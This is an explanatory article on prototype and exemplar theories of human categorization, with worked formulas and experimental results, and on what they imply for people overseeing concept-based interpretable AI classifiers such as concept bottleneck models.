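# What human categorization research implies for concept-based interpretable AI models

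## Human concepts, machine concepts and oversight

Concept-based interpretable AI models are classifiers that reach an answer through named properties, reference examples or stored cases, so a person can follow how they work. Psychologists have studied for about fifty years how people sort things into categories, which are sets of things people treat as the same kind, such as birds or fraudulent emails. Two of their accounts resemble these classifiers. In a prototype model, a person compares a new item with one summary of each category, while in an exemplar model, the person compares it with all the remembered members. The resemblance matters because whoever supervises these systems will probably expect them to categorize roughly as people do.

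In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species to build a network that identifies the species in a photograph. The network first estimates 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then works out the species from those estimates alone. A volunteer on a bird survey might have to check the output before it enters the record. The volunteer would see the photograph, a list of attributes and a species name.

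Oversight here means the volunteer's ability to anticipate the system's output, notice its errors, and correct them with the intended effect. Anticipating means knowing in advance, for example, that the system will have trouble with crows in poor light, which matters a lot when nobody has time to check every picture. Noticing means seeing that a name is wrong, or that it is right for a bad reason. Correcting means, for example, changing "black wings" from yes to no and getting the intended change of species.

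A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who realizes that the model has mistaken an artefact in an x-ray for a bone spur, and corrects that value by hand. They simulated such corrections by replacing some of the model's mistaken attribute values, and accuracy rose substantially. But the mistakes were already known in the simulation, so it didn't test whether a person would notice them.

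### From definitions to family resemblance

The traditional view is that a volunteer who thinks "crow" or "bird" has a definition in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, this theory holds that a concept has individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions, meaning that every member meets all of them and anything that meets all of them is a member. Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* tests this idea by defining a dog as "a four-legged animal that barks". The definition fails because a dog that loses a leg or its bark is still a dog. Features that all dogs do share, such as having blood and breathing, don't distinguish them from cats and people.

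Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho point out in *Categorization and Concepts* that nobody has managed to define most everyday concepts, so dogs are not a special case. Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" fails, because it would include the Pope. People disagree about membership, such as whether a starfish is a fish, and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found that the same people changed some of their answers between sessions. They also treat some members of a category as better examples than others, which a definition gives no reason to expect.

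Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, turned that last observation into a research programme in the 1970s. Her subjects rated typicality, or how good an example of its category an item is. Rosch reports in *Principles of Categorization* that people agree overwhelmingly in these ratings, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. Typicality also predicts how fast people confirm that an item belongs to its category and how early children learn that it does. Ordinary English reflects typicality too. People can call a penguin "technically a bird", but it would be odd to say that of a robin.

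In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) investigated what produces the typicality ratings. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday items, allowing 90 seconds per item. The items came from six categories, such as furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items in each. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then scored each item by adding the weights of its attributes. The score measures what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance, in which each member shares something with some of the others, but all the members have little or nothing in common. Four of the categories had exactly one attribute shared by all 20 items, and the other two had none. Yet the scores ranked the items almost as the typicality ratings had, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

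Correlations in natural categories cannot show what causes what, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings. Strings that shared more letters with others in their category were easier to learn and were rated more typical. Overlap with a competing category had the opposite effect. This fits the penguin, an atypical bird that resembles fish in swimming expertly and having fin-like wings.

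Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. They used this to explain why people insist that a category must have a common core even when they cannot name it. When people hear the category's name, they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. A volunteer who pictures ordinary birds is therefore likely to overrate how well any list of attributes covers the unusual ones.

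### Summaries or memories

These findings suggest that people keep a mental summary of each category. In Noba's version, the summary is a list of features (properties on which items can match or differ), each with a weight. For birds, wings and feathers have high weights, eating worms has a lower one, and living in Antarctica has a very low one, though not zero. A new animal counts as a bird if it matches the list well enough. Typical members match well, borderline ones barely match, and no feature has to be present in every case. The summary need not look like any actual member. Hampton notes in *Concepts as Prototypes* that the summary for apples has to allow for red, green, brown and yellow, but an apple with all four colours would hardly be typical.

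Rosch herself did not draw this conclusion. By 1978 she was warning that typicality ratings can rule out some theories of how the mind categorizes but cannot show which of the remaining ones is correct. Hampton reports that she also doubted whether people store concepts as prototypes.

In the exemplar account, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer put forward in the same year, a person compares the animal on the lawn with remembered birds, remembered squirrels and so on, rather than with a summary of each category. The person adds up the similarities for each category and picks the one with the highest total. This also explains typicality, since a robin resembles many remembered birds and a penguin resembles few. Exemplar models are also sensitive to particular cases. They give close matches extra influence, so someone who has seen one penguin can recognize the next from that memory,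 however much both differ from the average bird. Goldstone and colleagues cite a study in which doctors diagnosed a skin disorder more easily when the case looked like one they had seen before, even if the likeness lay in details they knew to be irrelevant.

Psychologists have not fully settled on either account, and in the 1990s some revived definitions in a weaker form, as simple rules plus a few remembered exceptions. Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people have several strategies and choose among them depending on the categories they face.

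### Three kinds of machine

A concept bottleneck model, the type that Koh and colleagues built, has a concept predictor that estimates named attributes and a task predictor that turns them into an answer. For birds, the task predictor is a weighted sum, so it looks much like the weighted feature list of prototype theory. The training labels strengthen the likeness because they give every bird of a species the same attributes. Koh and colleagues found the original attribute labels noisy and settled them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings".

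The resemblance is loose in other respects. Training sets the weights to tell species apart, while the weights in Noba's list record how common a feature is. In the version for knee x-rays, the task predictor is a small multi-layer network rather than a sum. Because of the majority vote, a volunteer who sees the words "black wings" beside a crow with visibly pale wings may not be able to tell whether the network misread the photograph or applied the label that its training data gave to crows in general.

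A prototype network scores an input by its similarity to a small set of learned reference parts or cases. It can display the ones that counted most, so the volunteer sees which earlier wing this wing resembled. Despite its name, it is not closely related to the prototype model. Hampton's prototype is an abstraction from the whole category, whereas the reference in a prototype network is often a piece of one training photograph, and a species may have several. The network's method seems closer to storing a few well-chosen examples than to storing a summary.

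An exemplar-based system stores many training cases and classifies a new input by the cases closest to it. This approach has long been linked to psychology. Goldstone and colleagues group exemplar models with the nearest-neighbour and case-based methods of computer science, because all of them give a new item the response that suited similar old ones. However, psychological models and neural networks often measure similarity differently. Psychologists often derive their feature space, the set of dimensions in which distance stands for dissimilarity, from people's similarity judgements, whereas a neural network derives its space from training. Two photographs that look quite different to a person may therefore be neighbours in the network's space.

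### Three ways for concepts to match

The claim that a machine "has the concept" of a crow could mean that the machine picks out the same things as a person. It could mean that the machine also agrees with the person about which birds are clear cases and which are doubtful. Or it could mean that the machine combines the evidence in the same way, so that a given change in the wings has the same effect on both their judgments.

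Each of these helps the volunteer differently. If the program picks out the same birds as the volunteer, most of its answers will be right. If it grades them as the volunteer does, its mistakes should fall mainly on birds the volunteer also finds odd, so the volunteer knows which answers to check. The volunteer can foresee what a correction will do only if the program combines evidence in a familiar way.

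People and models can agree on which items belong to a category and still disagree on how typical each item is. A perfect definition of "bird", if we had one, would include every bird but would not rank a robin above a penguin. Even people don't always judge membership by resemblance. Goldstone and colleagues note that people class whales and dolphins as mammals even though these animals have many of the features people associate with fish.

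A model and a person can also agree on what belongs to a category while relying on different evidence. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animals. Such a classifier gives the same answers as a person as long as the wolves stand in snow and the other animals do not. Testing on new photographs may not expose the difference, because they may be skewed in the same way as the training photographs, as Koh and colleagues warn about their own accuracy figures.

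Matching grades are better evidence, but they are not conclusive. Prototype and exemplar models can both rank the robin above the penguin, yet they work quite differently inside and disagree about unusual birds, where the volunteer most needs to know what will happen. Rane and colleagues similarly argue that a neural network may arrange words or images internally much as people do without using that arrangement in a human way.

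People can also combine evidence in the same way and still categorize things differently. For example, a Norwegian and an Australian birdwatcher who both identify birds by comparing them with birds they remember will disagree about what they see, because their memories differ.

### The concept alignment argument

The failure of definitions matters to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because much of what people want a system to respect cannot be written into it as a definition. *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, a 2015 workshop paper by Kaj Sotala, starts from this problem. Its abstract, as given in *New paper* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala was a research associate, names well-being and rights as examples. Some readers of *My new paper*, Sotala's post announcing the work, were puzzled that a concept could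 resist rigorous definition and still need to be specified. Sotala replied that a rigorous definition here meant one by necessary and sufficient criteria, and that a system might learn a concept without one. The hope was that the brain forms its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, so that a machine with similar rules might arrive at similar concepts. The example of the two birdwatchers suggests that similar rules can give different results when applied to different experience. The abstract in Sotala's post lists the embodied and social nature of human concepts among the possible complications.

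Rane and colleagues made the general argument in 2024 that people cannot settle whether a machine shares their values until they know that it means the same things by the words used to state those values. A young child who believes that a taller glass holds more juice will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair division, because they disagree about quantity rather than fairness. Fluent language does not show that a machine means what people mean, because the use of a word never fully fixes its meaning. They take this point from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word could mean a rabbit or an undetached part of one, and everything the linguist observes would fit both.

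Rane and colleagues accept that people do not share concepts exactly either, and they make ordinary human understanding the standard. One person may think of a red apple and another of a green one, but they understand each other well enough. Rane and colleagues also allow that alien concepts can be an advantage in discovery, as when the Go program AlphaGo won with a move that its opponent said no human would have made. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own.

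In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied machines that infer what people want by watching what they do. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked and goes to a fast food place instead. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked would wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food. In simulated mazes with the same structure, a standard inference program inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while a program that also accounted for what the walker might not know inferred the right one. Rane and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the harm from ignoring such gaps in knowledge. The limit grows with the mismatch between the walker's picture of the world and the real one, the size of the rewards, and the weight given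 to the future. It describes the worst case, so the usual harm may be smaller.

They then showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgements came much closer to those of the program that allowed for ignorance. So people can work out from behaviour alone that another agent sees a situation differently, which is what the volunteer has to do with the bird classifier. But the experimenters helped the participants by asking them outright whether the walker knew about the shortcuts, whereas nobody tells the volunteer which of the 112 attributes might stand for something other than its name.

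## How prototype and exemplar models compute a category

Psychologists have written both prototype and exemplar models as formulas for the chance that a person will put an item in one category rather than another. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) present the two side by side in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, and most of the steps are identical. Each model measures how far the item is from something in memory, turns that distance into a similarity, and turns the similarities into a choice. The models differ only in what they compare the item with. A prototype model uses a summary of each category, often an average of its members, while an exemplar model uses every remembered member.

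### From distance to choice

An item has a value on each dimension of the feature space. For a bird, the dimensions might be wing length and darkness of plumage. The distance between two items is the sum of their differences, each multiplied by a weight:

distance = w₁ × |x₁ − y₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − y₂| + …

Here x₁ and y₁ are the two items' values on the first dimension, and w₁ is the attention weight, or how much that dimension counts. The weights add up to 1, so a birdwatcher who attends more to plumage must attend less to wing length. If the weight for plumage is zero, two birds that differ only in plumage are at distance zero, and both models treat them as the same.

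The next step turns distance into similarity:

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

The constant e is about 2.718. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity drops towards 0 as distance grows, steeply at first and then more gently. The sensitivity parameter c sets how steep the drop is. When c is high, only near-copies of an item count as similar to it, but lowering c lets quite different items count too.

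The psychologist Roger Shepard found support for this curve in a range of experiments. *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process* (Navarro, 2006) summarizes his explanation for it. Things close together in a person's feature space tend to have the same practical consequences, such as being safe to eat. If the person doesn't know how far those consequences extend, the chance that a second thing shares them falls exponentially with its distance from the first.

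The last step is the choice. If S_A is the item's similarity to category A and S_B its similarity to category B, then:

chance of answering A = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

In the prototype model, an item's similarity to category A, written S_A, is its similarity to A's prototype. In the exemplar model, S_A is the sum of the item's similarities to all the remembered members of A. Both models assign an item three times as similar to A as to category B to A three times out of four.

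Medin and Schaffer introduced the first exemplar model of this kind, the context model, in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). They built it for features with only two values, such as red or blue. Each dimension has a number between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two items is multiplied by that number whenever they differ on the dimension, so one large difference can outweigh many likenesses. For example, a mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but nobody classifies it as one. In the model, this is because the multiplier for differing on being alive is near zero, which brings the whole product near zero. In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky extended the model to continuous dimensions, using the distance and similarity formulas above, as the generalized context model. The two versions agree for two-valued features, because adding distances in the exponent is the same as multiplying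 similarities.

Medin and Schaffer thought that a new item brings stored items to mind, and that more similar items are more likely to come. They didn't suppose that people do all this arithmetic. If a person answers with the category of the first item that comes to mind, the chance of answering A is A's share of the total similarity, as in the choice formula.

People often answer more consistently than a direct comparison of S_A and S_B predicts. Later versions of the generalized context model therefore raise both to a power, γ, before comparing them, which is called response scaling. If an item is three times as similar to A as to B, setting γ to 3 raises the probability of putting it in A from 75 percent to about 96 percent. Navarro explains that when γ is a whole number, this is equivalent to drawing one memory after another until one category is γ memories ahead.

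The psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that the exponent does more than make decisions firmer, and that adding it can amount to adding a prototype. Navarro considers several interpretations of the exponent without choosing one. The exponent does make the exemplar model more flexible than the prototype model. In the prototype model, raising e^(−c × distance) to the power γ only multiplies the sensitivity, c, by γ, so raising the sensitivity would have the same effect. In the exemplar model, the exponent applies to a sum, and no change in sensitivity has exactly the same effect.

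### Nine items and two predictions

Both models predict that people will classify typical members well. To tell the models apart, Medin and Schaffer needed an item that was close to the prototype but had few close neighbours in its own category. They built one from four features with two values each. In the order colour, shape, size and number, 1 stands for red, triangular, large and two figures, and 0 stands for green, circular, small and one figure. So 1110 is a single large red triangle, and 1010 is a single large red circle.

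Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. No single feature determines membership, but most values in A are 1 and most in B are 0. The usual prototypes are therefore 1111 and 0000, although B's members are evenly split on the second feature.

Suppose all four features get equal attention and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 6.4. The item 1110 differs from 1111 on one feature and from 0000 on three. Its similarities to the two prototypes are therefore 0.2 and 0.008, and the prototype model gives a 0.96 probability that people will call it A. The item 1010 differs from each prototype on two features, so both similarities are 0.04 and the probability is 0.50.

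The exemplar model compares each item with all nine stored items:

| Stored item | Mismatches with 1110 | Similarity to 1110 | Mismatches with 1010 | Similarity to 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A: 1010 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| A: 1011 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A: 1101 | 2 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.008 |
| A: 0111 | 2 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.008 |
| **Total for A** | | **1.32** | | **1.416** |
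| B: 1100 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| B: 0110 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| B: 0001 | 4 | 0.0016 | 3 | 0.008 |
| B: 0000 | 3 | 0.008 | 2 | 0.04 |
| **Total for B** | | **0.4096** | | **0.128** |
| **Chance of answering A** | | **0.76** | | **0.92** |

The order is now reversed. The two items have nearly the same total for A, but 1110's total for B is more than three times that of 1010. Two members of B, 1100 and 0110, differ from 1110 on a single feature, and a person may recall either one instead. The item 1010 has two such neighbours in A and none in B.

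This reversal depends on multiplying feature similarities as well as on storing examples. If similarity were the number of shared features, the exemplar model would agree with the prototype model. Members of A share 2.6 features on average with 1110 and 2.4 with 1010, while members of B share 1.75 with each, so 1110 would fit A better than 1010. Multiplication gives one close neighbour more weight than several moderately similar items, and an average doesn't show whether an item has close neighbours.

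If each prototype is the exact average of its category's members, the prototype model's chances become 0.80 for 1110 and 0.74 for 1010, but the order stays the same. The two items differ only on the second feature, where 1110 matches the A prototype and 1010 does not, so no set of attention weights can put 1010 ahead. The items tie only if the second feature gets no weight. In the exemplar model, the order can change. With equal weights, 1010 is ahead unless sensitivity is so low that a mismatch leaves more than about 0.8 of the similarity.

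The two models also predict different effects from changing a feature, which matters for the volunteer who corrects an attribute in the bird classifier. In the prototype model, with 1111 and 0000 as prototypes, changing the second feature from 1 to 0 divides the odds of A by 25, whatever the other features are. In the exemplar model, the same change raises the probability of A from 0.76 to 0.92 when it turns 1110 into 1010, but lowers it from 0.82 to 0.62 when it turns 1101 into 1001. Someone who categorizes by remembered examples may therefore expect the same correction to have different effects on different birds.

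### What the participants did

Medin and Schaffer recruited 32 people through newspaper advertisements and showed them the nine items as shapes on cards. The participants guessed A or B for each card and then heard whether they were right. They went through all nine cards up to 16 times, stopping early if they completed a round without an error, as 19 of them did. The match between shapes and codes varied from person to person, so no particular shape could produce the result.

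During training, participants made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, a statistically reliable difference in the direction the exemplar model predicts. In a later test without feedback, they called 1110 an A 78 percent of the time and 1010 an A 88 percent. These figures are close to the calculated 0.76 and 0.92, but the difference between the items on this test was not reliable.

The next experiment used the same nine codes for schematic faces, which varied in nose length, mouth height, and the height and spacing of the eyes. Medin and Schaffer chose faces because the clearest quantitative evidence for prototype models had come from faces. The task was harder, and only 14 of 32 participants completed an error-free round within 32 attempts. Participants averaged 5.5 errors on 1110 and 4.2 on 1010, but the difference was reliable only among those 14. In a later speed test, all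 14 answered faster on 1010 than on 1110. On the test without feedback, participants called each face A 97 percent of the time.

The reversal appeared during learning and in response times, but not clearly in people's final answers. Overall fit didn't separate the models much either. Medin and Schaffer gave the rival models, including the prototype model, a bonus for items seen in training, as if people also remembered something about each card. With the bonus, the rivals ranked the test answers for the shapes nearly as well as the context model did. The correlation between predicted and observed rankings was 0.79 for the rivals and 0.81 for the context model. But the bonus was the same for every trained item, so it cannot explain why 1010 was easier to learn than 1110.

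The shape experiment also weakened an older argument for prototypes, which held that people seem to form a summary of a category because they often classify its prototype very well without ever having seen it. Participants called A's prototype, 1111, an A 94 percent of the time, and none of them recognized that the card was new. But the exemplar model, which stores no summary, also gives 1111 a high chance of being called A (0.90 with the settings used above), because 1111 differs from four of the five stored members of A on only one feature and from every member of B on at least two.

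Forgetting had also seemed to support prototype models. Over several days, people lose more accuracy on the items they studied than on a prototype they never saw, as if a stored summary outlasted the memories of individual items. Medin and Schaffer instead treat forgetting as a blurring of stored items, so that a mismatch reduces similarity less. If the multiplier for each mismatch rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of calling the studied item 1010 an A falls from 0.92 to 0.72, while the chance for the unseen 1111 falls only from 0.90 to 0.77. The drop is larger for 1010 because it loses the benefit of an exact match, which 1111 never had.

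### Models with several prototypes

A person could also keep more than one summary for a category, perhaps one for songbirds and another for waterbirds. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms argue in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results* that both standard models become implausible for large, varied categories such as fruit or furniture. Nobody could remember every piece of furniture they had seen, and it would be strange to store an average of chairs, lamps and wardrobes.

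Their varying abstraction model divides each category into groups, averages the members of each group, and treats each average as a remembered item. The formulas for distance, similarity and choice stay the same. Putting the whole category in one group gives the prototype model, and giving every member its own group gives the exemplar model. There are 52 ways to divide the five members of A and 15 ways to divide the four members of B, which makes 780 models in all. The models between these two extremes keep some information that a single average loses. For example, the average of 1010 and 1011 still has a 1 on the first and third features and a 0 on the second, a combination that disappears in the average of all five members.

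The varying abstraction model can show which grouping best fits people's answers, but not how they arrived at that grouping. SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, is a model of that process. It starts with one cluster and adds another when the existing clusters predict the wrong category for an item. It may form only a few clusters for a regular category, but nearly as many clusters as items for an irregular one.

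### The dispute over thirty data sets

Other researchers reused Medin and Schaffer's nine items for more than twenty years. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho list versions with yearbook photographs, cartoon faces and drawings of rocket ships in *Concepts and Categorization*. Researchers liked such sets because the items were unfamiliar and easy to control, and because the theories made different predictions about them. They also hoped the results would apply to natural categories, but Goldstone and colleagues see no reason to assume that all concepts follow the same principles.

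Much of the case for exemplar models rested on this one structure, so Smith and Minda (2000), in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model*, reanalysed thirty data sets from eight articles. They argued that the structure may push people into memorizing, since the categories are small, hard to learn and poorly structured. Two members of A share 2 of their 4 features on average, only slightly more than the 1.65 shared by a member of A and a member of B, so the categories have little of the family resemblance that Rosch and Mervis found among everyday objects. Smith and Minda had already reported in *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998) that the prototype model did better early in learning when categories were larger and more distinct.

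They also argued that exemplar models fit the thirty data sets better only because they reproduce people's better performance on trained items. A trained item has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy, which accounts for most of the 1.32 in the table. Other models fitted equally well once they could also reproduce the better performance on trained items. A simpler kind of memory than exemplar models assume was enough to reproduce it, and the data sets as a whole did not show an important pattern that exemplar theory predicts.

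Nosofsky (2000) replied in *Exemplar representation without generalization?* that many of the thirty data sets could not distinguish the models, often because the experiment had not really tested Medin and Schaffer's structure. In six of them, for instance, participants had first learned which individual features were typical of each category. Nosofsky also found the simpler memory in Smith and Minda's revised prototype models implausible because it was all-or-none. Such a memory helps with the trained item but not with its neighbours, and the exemplar model relies on neighbours to predict that 1010 is easier to classify than 1110.

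Vanpaemel and colleagues fitted all 780 of their models to the same thirty data sets. The exemplar model had the best average rank, about 83rd, although it came first in only two data sets. The prototype model never came first, and its average rank was about 252nd. Twenty-five models came first at least once, so no single way of grouping the items describes everyone. The analysis did not use response scaling, so the exponent that Smith and Minda objected to did not contribute to the exemplar model's success.

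In a direct comparison, the prototype model beat the exemplar model in nine of the thirty data sets. Three came from experiments in which people had to answer under a deadline, and the other six came from experiments that Nosofsky or Vanpaemel and colleagues considered doubtful tests of the structure. Surprisingly, the exemplar model still had the best average rank in the data sets where participants were told to use a prototype or a rule. Under deadlines, however, the best model had two summaries for A and one for B, and the ordinary prototype model came second. These are only a few data sets, but they suggest that a volunteer who has to check photographs quickly may rely on cruder summaries than one who has time to compare them with remembered birds.

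The reanalysis gives reasonable support to the exemplar model for these nine items, but it measured only how closely each model fitted people's answers. A more flexible model can fit better without better describing what people do. Vanpaemel and colleagues cite an estimate that the exemplar model is about 1.8 times as complex as the prototype model, a difference they regard as moderate but did not correct for. Because the reanalysis used the same nine items, it also could not address Smith and Minda's first objection, that people may learn such small and confusing categories differently from the ones they meet elsewhere.

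## When people behave like prototype or exemplar learners

Smith and Minda had already compared small, confusing categories with larger, clearer ones in their 1998 paper. They also questioned the usual practice of fitting models to people's answers at the end of training, because by then people had seen the same few items so often that they might have memorized them. To see what happens earlier, Smith and Minda fitted both models separately to each stage of learning.

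### Fourteen nonsense words

In the first experiment, 32 students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two groups of seven. On each trial, a student saw one word, pressed a key for group 1 or group 2, and heard a whoop for a correct answer or a buzz for a wrong one. Each student went through the full set 28 times, for a total of 392 trials.

The words came from pairs of prototypes, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", which have different letters in every position. There were four pairs, and each student saw words from only one of them. Half of the students learned categories that each contained an exception item, a member that resembles the opposing category more than its own. For the pair above, category A contained gafuzi itself, five words that differ from it in one letter (wafuzi, gyfuzi, gasuzi, gafuri and gafuzo), and the exception wysezo, which shares five of its six letters with wysero,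 the prototype of category B. Category B had the same structure, with gafezi as its exception. The other students learned categories without exceptions, in which every word shared at least four letters with its own prototype.

Smith and Minda divided the trials into blocks of 56, in which each word appeared four times. They fitted the models to each student separately because group averages can hide differences between people, and they had found in earlier work that averaging put the prototype model at a disadvantage. Their prototype model used an attention-weighted count of matching letters instead of the exponential curve, and both models allowed for some guessing. For each word, they squared the difference between the predicted and actual share of A answers, then added the 14 results. A total of 0.49 means the model typically missed by about 19 percentage points.

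Over the first three stretches, the prototype model's average error was 0.49 for the categories with exceptions, against 0.54 for the exemplar model. For the categories without exceptions, the errors were 0.46 and 0.54. These differences look small, so Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes and fitted both models to their answers. The prototype model's advantage for these simulated learners was 0.07, about the same as for the real students. By the last stretch, its advantage for the real students had disappeared, and it fitted better for only 10 of the 32.

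A second experiment extended training to 560 trials, and this time the exemplar model clearly fit better by the end. Over the last three stretches, its error for the categories with exceptions was 0.30, compared with 0.65 for the prototype model. For the categories without exceptions, its error was 0.20, compared with 0.43. The prototype model's early advantage reappeared only for the categories with exceptions.

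The third experiment used small categories, and the results were very different. Each category had four members, all four-letter words, which resembled their prototype much less closely. The prototype model never had an advantage, and by the end its errors were more than five times the exemplar model's. A fourth experiment, with drawings of bugs, gave similar results for both large and small categories, although the exemplar model's late advantage on the large categories was not quite statistically reliable.

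The objection had some merit, and people do seem to learn small and confusing categories differently. But the small categories also had shorter words, and each word came up 70 times instead of 40, so we can't tell from the experiments which of these differences mattered.

### Why exceptions decide the matter

For more than 200 trials in the second experiment, the students got much better at classifying the prototypes but no better at classifying the exceptions. They misclassified exceptions such as wysezo about as reliably as they classified ordinary members correctly, although they had seen each exception more than 16 times and had heard the buzz after every mistake. Smith and Minda concluded that people start by assuming that categories are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of features and one threshold can tell them apart without error. That assumption is false for categories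 with exceptions like these.

The prototype model makes the same mistake, and learning can't correct it as long as all six letters get equal attention. Wysezo differs in five letters from gafuzi, the prototype of its own category, and in only one from wysero, the prototype of the other. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, wysezo is 625 times as similar to the wrong prototype as to the right one, and higher sensitivity increases that ratio, which makes the wrong answer more certain.

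Shifting attention doesn't help much either. Wysezo shares only its fifth letter, z, with gafuzi. If that letter gets more than half the attention, the model classifies wysezo correctly but gets gafuri wrong, because gafuri differs from gafuzi in exactly that letter. Gafuri and wysezo have no letters in common, so the model's chances of getting them right always add up to 1, which is no better than guessing on this pair.

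The exemplar model can learn both because it compares wysezo with a stored copy of wysezo. The table shows the chance of a correct answer, calculated using the formulas from the previous section with equal attention to all letters.

| Similarity left after each mismatch | Prototype model, gafuri | Prototype model, wysezo | Exemplar model, gafuri | Exemplar model, wysezo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
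| 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

When each mismatch halves the similarity, the exemplar model also gets wysezo wrong more often than right, because the six similar words in category B outweigh the one stored copy. The model gets wysezo right more often than wrong once sensitivity exceeds about 6. In the second experiment, the sensitivity that Smith and Minda estimated for the categories with exceptions rose to 13.5 by the end, which gives a probability of about 0.86 that wysezo is classified correctly.

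The exemplar model does not fit the early stage well, when the students did very well on the prototypes and very badly on the exceptions. Settings that matched the students' low scores on the exceptions made the model underestimate their performance on the prototypes by 19 percent on average. When it matched the prototypes, it overestimated performance on the exceptions by 44 percent. Smith and Minda tried 3,000 random settings, and none matched both the high prototype scores and the low exception scores.

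They gave two reasons why prototypes would come first. Students learn something about which letters are typical from every word, but they learn about "wysezo" in particular on only one trial in 14. Comparing a word with the prototypes also gives a clearer signal. In the version without exceptions, "benuly" shares five of its six letters with its prototype, "banuly", and one with the opposing prototype, so 83 percent of the matches favour the right category. If a student compares it with all 14 stored words, only 69 percent of the matches do, because the stored words also contain untypical letters.

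### Getting the early pattern from exemplars

Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 2002 that an exemplar model alone could produce the early pattern. Hutchinson and colleagues note that this reply depends on response scaling, an exponent that makes choices more deterministic than the similarities alone would.

The effect appears with the settings that Smith and Minda estimated for the early trials, a sensitivity of 2 and an exponent of 3.4. With equal attention and no exponent, the exemplar model gives gafuzi a 0.73 chance of a correct answer and wysezo 0.40. Adding the exponent changes these to 0.97 and 0.20, even though the model uses no prototype. At low sensitivity a learner hardly tells the individual words apart, so wysezo looks slightly more like a B word than an A word, and the exponent turns this into a fairly firm mistake.

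Smith and Minda had anticipated this. They found that an exemplar model with the exponent imitates a prototype model best when the exponent is near 3 and sensitivity is near 2, almost exactly the values that fitted the students. They thought it more illuminating to say that the students were using prototypes than to say that two parameters happened to have these values. They could also point to a 1978 study by Stephen Reed, in which people learned categories much faster than they learned to tell the items apart. Learners who cannot yet tell the items apart would struggle to compare a new item with each of them.

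This seems a good reason to describe early learning in terms of prototypes, but it doesn't show that people store prototypes. If two formulas give the same answers, we can't determine from the answers which one people use, and we would expect low sensitivity from someone who still confuses the items.

### How often items come back

Smith and Minda's students came to rely more on individual items over time. Memory research had suggested the opposite, since memory for studied items fades faster than memory for an unseen prototype. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, tried to explain both findings by how often items recur.

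In a typical experiment, every item is equally likely to come up next, but in ordinary life, things that appeared recently are more likely to appear again. For example, a name in yesterday's newspaper headlines is more likely to be in today's than one last seen a year ago. Devraj and colleagues reasoned that people gain little from remembering particular old items if those items seldom return.

Devraj and colleagues tested this with 14 nonsense words, again with one exception in each category, over 616 trials. One group repeatedly went through the full set of words in random order. For the other group, a new word arrived every 35 trials, appeared often at first, and then became steadily rarer. In the first group, accuracy and the exemplar model's advantage both rose with practice. In the second group, both were high while a word was new and frequent, and declined as it became rare. They concluded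 that people keep memories of individual items while these are useful and rely on prototypes once the memories have faded.

Hutchinson and colleagues agree about the behaviour but explain it without any prototypes. In their model, people store only exemplars, and the strength of each memory declines with the number of trials since the item last appeared:

strength = delay^(−β)

The model multiplies an item's similarity to each stored word by the strength of that memory, then adds up the results. In the simulation, β was 0.7, so a memory's strength is 1 after one trial, 0.2 after ten trials, and 0.04 after a hundred.

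Forgetting individual items reduces accuracy most for exceptions. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, and a person's memory of wysezo has faded to a fifth of the strength of the other memories. The chance of classifying wysezo correctly drops from 0.71 to 0.34, because no other member of category A resembles it. If the memory of gafuri fades as much, the chance drops only from 0.97 to 0.92, because other members of its category resemble it. Someone who forgets individual items therefore starts misclassifying exceptions again, as beginners do, and looks like someone who has switched to a prototype.

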